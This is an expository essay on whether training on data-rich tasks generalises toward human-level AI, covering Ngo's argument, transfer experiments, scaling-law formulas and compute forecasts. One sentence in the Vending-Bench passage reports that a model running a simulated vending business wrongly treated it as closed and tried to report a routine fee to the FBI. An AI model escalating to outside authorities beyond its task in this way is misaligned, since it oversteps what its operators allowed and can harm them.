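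Psychologists have found much less transfer in individual people's learning. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, reviewed experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and found little or no benefit to other abilities in the better-designed studies. This is not a direct counterexample, because training in Ngo's analogy corresponds to evolution rather than to school. But it shows that learning a demanding skill doesn't necessarily make people better at other things, so step 3 depends heavily on which tasks developers choose.

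Step 1 has also become weaker since 2020. Ngo was thinking mainly of reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of attempts. A language model can instead be trained on thousands of business memoirs, court judgments and case studies, which contain a lot of indirect evidence about what chief executives do. Ngo leaves open that direct training could produce a superhuman chief executive, but thinks generalisation would probably produce one first.

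### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do

When Ngo was writing, the best evidence for step 3 came from two language models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could still answer questions, summarise articles and translate, all at a rudimentary level.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, explain why this might happen. A language model assigns a probability to a text x, made up of the symbols s₁ to sₙ, by predicting each symbol from the ones before it:

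$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Web pages contain many examples of people doing tasks. When a page gives a French sentence followed by "which translates as", a language model can predict the next words well only by translating. A model that predicted all text perfectly could therefore do every task that people demonstrate in text. It was uncertain whether training would get close enough to perfect prediction for this to matter.

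Translation was the most surprising result, because Radford and colleagues had removed non-English pages from the training data. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in what remained, about 500 times less than similar projects had used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than translating word by word with a dictionary.

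Its other results were just as uneven. It scored 55 on questions about a passage, and people scored 89, but it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It summarised news articles when "TL;DR:" appeared after them, though its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look up documents answered 30% to 50% correctly.

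Ngo was too generous in describing GPT-2 as achieving state-of-the-art results on many other language tasks. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight datasets, but those datasets tested how well it could predict text, the task it had trained on. Its clearest record on a different task was on a set of 273 puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, where it got 70.7% right, 7 points above the previous record.

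GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it an instruction alone, with one worked example, or with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. The parameters stayed fixed, so GPT-3 could learn from the examples only while processing the prompt.

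| Test | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Anagrams with the first and last letters in place | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Words spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Given many examples, GPT-3 matched or beat every system that answered the trivia questions from memory, including ones trained on the test's own questions. College applicants had averaged 57% on the analogies. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On a standard collection of eight language tests, it scored 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best specially trained system.

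So training on one data-rich task, predicting text, had produced some ability at dozens of others. This supports step 3 if the other tasks really were new to the models.

### Telling generalisation from recall

A model trained on much of the web may have already seen the text it is tested on. To check, Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data for runs of eight words that also appeared in the tests. On average, 3.2% of a test's runs appeared in GPT-2's training data, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the test's own training set. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, leaving out every passage with any overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

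GPT-2 also could not have memorised the questions about passages, because they came out after OpenAI had stopped collecting web pages for its training data. About 15% of the news articles among the passages were in that data, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. Radford and colleagues also compared GPT-2's predictions on its training text with its predictions on web pages they had kept out of its training data. It did about equally well on both, whereas a model that had mostly memorised its training text would have done much better on that text.

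Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, and it got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. They searched the training data for 2,000 of these problems, written either with a plus sign or with the word "plus", and found 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake people make when calculating an answer rather than looking it up in a table.

GPT-3's accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit addition to about 25% on four-digit addition and under 10% on five-digit addition. A person who understands column addition makes more mistakes with longer numbers, but their accuracy doesn't fall this sharply. GPT-3 seems to have learned something between a table of answers and a general method.

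The scrambled-word tasks test whether a model can learn a task from its prompt. People rarely insert random punctuation between the letters of a word, and GPT-3 could hardly ever remove it when given only an instruction, so its improvement with examples looks like learning. Brown and colleagues say they can't be sure the training data contained nothing similar, and they leave open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises tasks it was trained on.

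Searching for matching words also misses paraphrases and translations. More fundamentally, no search can determine how similar a training example has to be before success counts as recall. A stricter test keeps whole tasks out of training.

### Experiments that kept tasks out of training

DeepMind researchers carried out something close to Ngo's proposal a year after he made it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscapes and the games. A player might have to hold a purple sphere while staying out of an opponent's sight. The agents trained on about 700,000 games, and the program kept adjusting the selection so that each agent's tasks were neither too easy nor too hard. Without this adjustment, performance fell by around 65%.

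The final agent scored in every test task that a person could solve, although none had appeared in training. It also played hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which were not among its training games. In one world the researchers put the goal on a high ledge and left out the ramp that training worlds always had. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues caution that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving objects around when stuck.

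Scoring in a task is a low bar, because an agent only has to meet its goal at one of the 900 moments in a game. The test tasks were also mostly new arrangements of familiar parts. Every game uses the same controls and physics, objects come in four shapes and three colours, and the goals combine a few relations such as holding, seeing and being near.

With further training, the agent could also learn harder tasks that agents starting from scratch often failed completely. Stooke and colleagues describe this as a small amount of training because it took about 30 minutes. But it involved 100 million steps, which would take about 150 days of continuous play at XLand's normal speed of 900 steps every two minutes. A new chief executive who needed that much practice for each unfamiliar problem could not do the job, although a computer can fit the practice into far less time than a person can.

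*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 simulated tasks. This breadth came mostly from the task-based approach, because Gato learned each task by imitating recordings of it. Its breadth also made it worse at Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on those games beat the average human at 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato.

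To measure transfer, the researchers removed all data for four tasks, trained a smaller version of Gato on the rest, and then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each missing task. They compared it with networks that had less prior training or none.

| Task kept out | Effect of earlier training |
| --- | --- |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All the data together helped most; images and text alone gave no benefit |
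| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data together helped most; images and text alone made the result worse |
| Collecting apples in order in a 3D world | Data from similar 3D worlds was enough; images and text alone also helped |
| Boxing on an Atari console | No earlier training helped; starting from nothing seemed to work best |

The researchers suspect that boxing did not benefit because its images look unlike anything else in the data. Another experiment tested Gato on a real robot. All of its earlier stacking data had shown red blocks on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Transfer was very large between the two kinds of stacking and absent or negative between boxing and everything else, which is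 roughly what the psychologists found in people.

Companies now train language models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, because a computer can check the answers. These are the data-rich tasks that Ngo had in mind, so whether the gains carry over to other subjects is a good test of step 3. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluated more than 20 reasoning models that were strong at mathematics. Some had also improved in other areas, including tasks that need little reasoning, but others had not.

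In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but did not improve its performance on all other tasks.

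Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simple account of reasoning. A language model first selects a strategy, such as algebra or checking every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded strategies more likely, including on other problems that the model treats as similar. Performance on a new problem improves if the problem requires one of those strategies and gets worse if it requires one that training has suppressed. The effect also depends on which strategies the model was likely to use before training, so the same training can help one model and harm another.

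Such training may give a model new abilities, or it may only make the model use old ones more reliably. Suppose that before this training, a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it will solve nearly all of them at least once. After training, it might always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest. Its score on one attempt has then risen from 1% to 60%, while its score on 1,024 attempts has fallen from almost 100% to 60%.

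Cheng and colleagues usually saw a milder version of this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that Qwen could rarely do, training on mathematics raised its score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt per problem and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Across 240 questions, training reduced the average number of different strategies in Qwen's answers from 3.24 to 2.66 per question, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the untrained model had always compared every pair of positions in a text, while the trained one usually used a much faster search. The untrained model might have found the faster search with more attempts, so the result doesn't prove that the strategy was new to the model.

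A model that uses its existing abilities more reliably is still useful to someone who wants a machine that can run a company. But the experiments undermine the idea that training on hard problems automatically makes a model better at everything. They used small models and only 200 training steps, while leading companies train much larger models on many more kinds of task, so the results don't show how much transfer the best models get.

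### The first-step fallacy

Even clear transfer might not lead to general intelligence. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, noticed that when a computer did something for the first time, even very badly, people assumed it would do the job well after a little more development. He argued that getting from nothing to a bad performance is usually much easier than getting from a bad performance to a good one.

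Hubert Dreyfus extended this to the whole field and called it the first-step fallacy. He objected to the belief that AI researchers were moving along a continuum with human intelligence at its end, so that any improvement to any program counted as progress. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists the same belief first among four fallacies about AI. People had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. Mitchell argued that the obstacle each time was common sense, the huge body of everyday knowledge people use without noticing.

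This is a good objection to inferring general AI from success at a single task. A monkey at the top of a tree is closer to the moon, but nothing it has learned will help it leave the atmosphere. The objection is weaker when improvement spreads to tasks that the developers weren't working on. Better versions of Deep Blue still couldn't play draughts, but GPT-3, which differed from GPT-2 mainly in size and data, was much better at translation, trivia and arithmetic. Bar-Hillel's original version fits GPT-2's translations very well, since they were bad and might have stayed bad. Language models now translate between major languages well enough for ordinary use, so in this case the longer second stage, from bad translation to good, took only a few years. That stage might take far longer for other abilities, possibly including lasting memory.

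### Whether the patterns are shallow

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that general AI was coming but described GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. In a written debate in September 2021, Ngo took him to mean that such a system would need a sudden change in how it worked before it could reason reliably about unfamiliar subjects, such as open scientific problems.

Ngo replied that memorising patterns and understanding them lie on a continuum. A system that has to store more and more patterns must start to represent them abstractly and to infer some parts from others. When the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of it. For example, a table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and a table for numbers below 100,000 has ten billion, but the rule for carrying takes the same few lines in either case. The more sums a network of limited size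 has to get right, the more it gains by learning the rule.

Ngo also pointed out that human brains closely resemble those of chimpanzees, and that the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, which left little time for evolution to produce a fundamentally new way of thinking. He preferred to explain the difference between the species by small adaptations and culture, which lets people build on what others have discovered. If he is right, a pattern learner could reach human-level reasoning without a sudden change. He conceded that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he was using his theory to explain their success afterwards and had not predicted it.

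Yudkowsky answered that someone could accept the continuum and still doubt that systems built like GPT-3 would reach its far end. Earlier kinds of neural network had also learned shallow patterns and then had trouble with deeper ones. In his view, people get more depth from fewer patterns, and adding patterns might never make up for the difference.

Ngo went further in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan. He agreed that general AI would need real reasoning but suggested that reasoning is itself a kind of pattern matching, in which the patterns need the right sort of justification. Mathematicians picture numbers as objects, for example, and scientists borrow metaphors from other fields. He also said that memorising a large set of rules of thumb can be enough in a narrow field, but that long projects, varied surroundings and scarce data all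 force a system to "get more out of less".

The two men agreed about one test case. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems before it was fully general, and Yudkowsky thought an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, before any AI was powerful enough to end the world. Mathematicians used AI to obtain a proof in November 2026. Both theories allowed for this, so it doesn't decide between them, but it makes "shallow" a poor description of the latest systems, because they couldn't have recalled a proof that didn't exist yet. Yudkowsky's other point still has some force, because these systems learn from far more text than any person could read.

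### How Ngo's predictions turned out

Ngo expected task-specific training to work better than generalisation in some areas. In 2020 he predicted that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before generalisation did, and he thought it might also automate most of medicine, law and mathematics.

The prediction about cars has held up well. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with human driving in the same areas and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo built its system for driving, and no general-purpose model has a comparable record. But the cars work only in areas Waymo has prepared, and remote staff advise them in situations the software can't resolve. Waymo has also tested a driving model based on Google's Gemini, so future cars may combine the two approaches.

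The suggestion about the professions has proved less accurate. Task-specific systems have automated only small parts of medicine and law. Their successes in medicine include a program that American regulators approved in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. Lawyers who use AI to draft or summarise documents mostly rely on general language models.

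The change is clearest in mathematics. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. These models had practised on huge numbers of mathematics problems, so their success can't be credited to generalisation alone. The successful method has been to train models broadly on text first and then intensively on tasks with plenty of data. Ngo's division into two approaches doesn't describe this combination very well.

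Freelance work is a better test of step 4, because the jobs are varied and each has its own requirements. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents projects that professionals had been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent succeeded on a project if its work was judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, about twice as many as GPT-6 Astra.

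That is a large improvement in thirteen months, and it would be hard to achieve with a separate system for every kind of project. Developers may still have trained their models on similar work, so the score doesn't show how far the models had to generalise. Freelance projects are also unlike Ngo's hardest case, the job of a chief executive. A project comes with a written brief and ends when the client accepts the result, while a chief executive has to decide what the company should do and deal with the consequences for years.

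*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well models could run a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500 and had to find suppliers by email, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But in its worst run the model sold nothing, and in another it treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

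Anthropic then let a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that it could have bought for $15. The shop lost money, but newer models with better software made it mostly profitable later that year.

All these models could do most of the individual tasks, but they had more trouble remembering their decisions and keeping to a sensible plan over weeks. Those skills are closer to the part of a chief executive's job that Ngo considered hard to train directly. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, but running a shop in a friendly office is still a very easy test of whether a machine could run a large company.

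## Whether scaling up existing methods is enough

According to steps 6 and 7 of the argument, ability at new tasks increases with model size, data and compute, and can keep increasing until the model performs at human level across a wide range of tasks. If both steps are right, AI companies already know roughly how to build general AI and mainly need bigger budgets. Few AI researchers believed this before 2020, and the earliest versions of the idea were about hardware alone.

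### From faster computers to the scaling hypothesis

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the speed of the brain from the retina. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its speed at 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He also claimed that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines. On his account, AI made little progress between 1960 and 1990 because the computers its researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions per second.

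The hardware forecast has held up, although Grace (2015) reports that Moravec became less confident and in 2009 expected to wait another 20 or 30 years. The best graphics cards for home computers now perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second. But training a leading model takes many thousands of faster chips running for months, so having a desktop computer as fast as a brain has mattered much less than the total computation a company could pay for.

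Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reduced the argument from hardware to two premises: processing power greater than a brain's will be cheap within several decades, and people will probably write human-level software within two decades after that. The conclusion is that human-level AI will arrive before 2060. Most of the dispute was about the second premise. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's successes, such as chess and speech recognition, were problems researchers already thought were limited by speed. Other researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and a faster machine might not help with those. Hanson also asked whether AI would arrive sooner if funders fired most researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that a thousand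 researchers with ordinary computers would have fast enough machines in year 20, and ten researchers with supercomputers would have them in year 14, but ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. He therefore accepted that hardware was not the only input, but still called it "the pacing factor for AI".

Chalmers, who thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, would have rejected even that, and so would Yudkowsky. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky imagines an argument with Moravec in 1988 over Moravec's forecast of strong AI by about 2010. He thought the brain's speed was no better a guide to when AI would arrive than its 20-watt power consumption, because the compute a machine needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence. In 2010 the record seemed to support this view, as hardware had improved about a billionfold since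 1970 and AI had improved far less.

Other people had begun to doubt that designers needed to understand intelligence. In November 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano described "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave it a probability of more than 10%. He said that programmers could already write down a learning system that might become generally intelligent with enough computing power, and that nobody had a convincing argument that it wouldn't. He wanted safety researchers to concentrate on this possibility because they could start work on it immediately.

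*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) added a historical argument. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers began by building human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped only for a while, and general methods that used far more computation, either to search through possibilities or to learn from data, eventually did better. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, rather than what people have already discovered.

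This is good evidence about which of two approaches wins as computers get cheaper, but it doesn't show that the winning approach reaches human level. In all four examples, researchers could also easily measure success. The lesson may even count against language models, which get an enormous amount of human knowledge from the text they learn from. Sutton himself made roughly this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

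The writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3. The hypothesis is that general intelligence comes from applying simple artificial neurons and learning algorithms to varied experience on a large enough scale. Branwen argued, as Ngo later did against Yudkowsky, that a network with enough data has to replace superficial tricks with general rules. His new evidence was that the returns to scaling had not collapsed. He had suspected that scaling would be hard to justify beyond about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and was still improving at the expected rate. It had also cost only about $5 million, so companies could afford to scale a hundred or a thousand times further. Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, but within three years they had done both.

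### What the scaling law predicts

Branwen relied on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Researchers at OpenAI had published an influential one for language models earlier in 2020. It implied that a company with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and text should instead grow equally. They summarised their results in this formula:

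$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the model's error at predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Researchers calculate the error by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging. An error of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

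E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can always know how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on too little text. The other letters are constants, and the first published values for them were wrong.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
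| Original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated the corrected values in *Chinchilla Scaling*, after recovering the results of 240 training runs from the colours and positions of dots in a chart. They had noticed that the original margins of error were implausibly small and would have required about 600,000 runs. The original constants also gave an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods in the original paper gave about 20. One of the original researchers confirmed that these problems arose because their fitting program had stopped too early. It had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made them look too small. The corrected constants give a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods.

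Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP). Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by building Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute but was four times as large and trained on much less text. If a company has a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and divides the increase equally between parameters and tokens, N and D each become ten times larger. The table uses the corrected constants.

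| | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Total with floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100 times the compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 times the compute | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

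The hundredfold increase lowers the total error by only about 4%, from 1.974 to 1.886, and raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 15.2%. But the error above the floor, which is the only part a model can remove, falls by 56%, from 0.157 to 0.069. The next hundredfold increase removes about 56% of the remaining error above the floor.

These figures are uncertain. With the original constants, the hundredfold run would have an error of 1.806, which is below the corrected floor. So two fits to much the same data give different answers about whether any model could do that well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), which fits another version, puts the floor at about 1.76 to 1.79. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly. The form of the equation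 matters too. *Skaling* (2026) tests a rival to Chinchilla's formula. When the researchers fitted both to an L-shaped selection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about six times as large as the rival's at the furthest extrapolations. When they used the full set of runs, the two did about equally well there.

Shorter extrapolations of this kind have worked very well. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

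### From error to abilities

General AI depends on what a system can do, but the formula predicts only its average error. Suppose that being able to add long numbers affects only one token in 10,000. A model that goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99% lowers its error on those tokens by 4.6, but its average error by only 0.00046. The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the average error by 0.088. About 190 new abilities of this size could account for that drop, but so could slightly better guesses at common words.

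Small reductions in error have accompanied large improvements. Chinchilla's predicted error is only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Nobody could have calculated that gain from the formula. Branwen raised this problem in 2020, asking how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge and when, but he had no answer.

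In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an invented believer and an invented sceptic argue about this gap. The believer points out that scores on many tests have risen steadily with compute. The sceptic replies that anyone could answer most questions on tests like MMLU with a quick web search, so a rising score may show only that a larger model remembers more facts. That was a fair criticism of the tests of 2023, but it is harder to make about the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

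Researchers can also extrapolate test scores directly. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) recommend combining results from many tests into a single scale, so that models evaluated on different tests can be compared. They also cite cases in which simple scaling laws broke down. Extrapolating scores avoids having to infer abilities from error, but it covers only abilities that somebody has thought to test.

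The record since 2020 therefore supports step 6 well. Step 7 also requires that training reward the abilities models still lack. This is plausible for reasoning, since a reader who follows an argument can often predict how it continues. It is much less plausible for lasting memory, because predicting a fixed collection of text does not reward a model for remembering what a particular customer told it last month.

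### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released a model called o1, companies have also been scaling two other things.

Developers can scale up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They can also scale up the compute used for each answer by having a model write out its working first. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that writes 100,000 tokens of working uses a thousand times as much compute as one that answers in 100. Longer working helps a model for much the same reason that paper helps a person multiply two large numbers. It breaks a hard problem into easy steps and gives a chance to notice mistakes.

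OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, up from 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. With no further training, o1 solved 83% when it tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer.

Whether this vindicates the scaling hypothesis depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. Patel's sceptic said in 2023 that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could raise a language model's underlying abilities, and that without a method like that, language models would fail for lack of data. Companies have since made reinforcement learning work for this. Their success doesn't confirm the claim that larger text predictors would be enough by themselves, because companies stopped relying on text prediction alone before anyone found out whether it was enough. But Branwen had described text prediction as only a big part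 of the answer, and Sutton had named search and learning, both of which AlphaZero used in 2017, as the two methods that benefit most from more computation.

By the end of 2026, reinforcement learning and long reasoning are clearly existing methods. They required no new theory of intelligence, so a general AI built with them would be prosaic in Christiano's sense. But if the list of existing methods grows whenever researchers invent something, the claim that existing methods are enough can never turn out to be false. The claim therefore needs a date, and the version worth arguing about now is that the methods known in December 2026 are enough, given more compute and ordinary engineering.

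### Whether money and data will run out

Genewein and colleagues explain that progress has been affordable so far, even if each hundredfold increase in compute removes only about half of the avoidable error, because effective compute has grown quickly. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, so they estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes two years.

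Spending can't grow like this for long. After ten years it would be almost 10,000 times as high, and the largest companies already spend over $100 billion a year. Without growth in spending, a hundredfold increase would take about three years, and with better hardware alone it would take eleven. So most of the progress that people attribute to scaling over the next decade would have to come from research on algorithms. This research has mostly produced many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, so it is reasonable to count it as ordinary engineering. But a company that stopped doing research and only bought more chips would fall behind quickly.

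The same point applies to a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord, which the essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) uses to argue that scaling is almost finished. By his figures, companies would need a million data centres and five times the world's electricity to expand reinforcement learning by as much again as they already had. This is a good reason not to expect much from expanding reinforcement learning at today's efficiency. But if hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates above, the cost would fall a millionfold in about nine years.

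Text limits scaling more than money does. The ten-thousandfold run in the table needs 140 trillion tokens, and in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that all usable public human-written text comes to about 300 trillion tokens. Training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) extends the formula with a term for overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. This term grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the amount of distinct text, so if the model keeps growing after the text runs out, its predictions eventually get worse.

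Companies also have a reason to use more text than the formula gives. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users often prefers a smaller model trained on much more text, because it costs less to run.

Patel's sceptic used the shortage of text to make a forecast that proved far too pessimistic. According to one extrapolation, a model that could write a convincing scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training, and therefore 100,000 times as much good text as seemed to exist. This was a reasonable inference from the scaling law, but models trained with far less compute have since produced new mathematics, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. The extrapolation was too high by a factor of many millions, probably because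 it assumed that models would go on learning only by predicting text.

Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own data. As Patel's believer describes it, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can learn from that success until it solves ten in a hundred, then ninety, and then move on to harder problems. The method requires only that answers be easier to check than to find, which is true of proofs and programs but much less true of psychotherapy or closed-door negotiations, two of the examples in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*. Few recordings of them exist, mostly for privacy reasons, and no program can reliably determine whether a therapy session went well. The work of Ngo's chief executive presents the same difficulty. More compute helps with these jobs only if skills learned on checkable problems transfer to them, and experiments on transfer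 gave mixed results.

### Slow learning and fixed parameters

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* was originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", which describes its main argument better. It defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data, much as Chollet does. Its central example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional player who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much experience.

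One reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution, which gave people brains already suited to learning about the world. Even if that explains why people learn more easily, it doesn't help someone who wants a machine that can learn a new job in a month. A better reply, from Moravec's 1998 essay, is that every animal has to learn for itself, whereas a company can train a program once and copy it. If a million copies share the result, 60,000 years of practice comes to about three weeks per copy. For any skill that stays much the same, slow learning mainly adds to the cost of making the program.

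Some of the best StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its parameters stayed fixed while opponents who met it repeatedly learned its weaknesses. The essay argues that nearly all jobs similarly require skills that keep changing, since customers, colleagues and rivals all adapt. On that basis, it puts the chance of general AI arriving before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000.

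That figure reflects far too much confidence. The essay also pointed out that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field, and said it was doubtful that even a millionfold increase in training would change this. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents found the proof about fluid flow. Language models can also adapt by using the information in their context, without changing their parameters. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in the ARC-AGI-3 games is hard to reconcile with the claim that such systems inevitably learn thousands of times more slowly than people.

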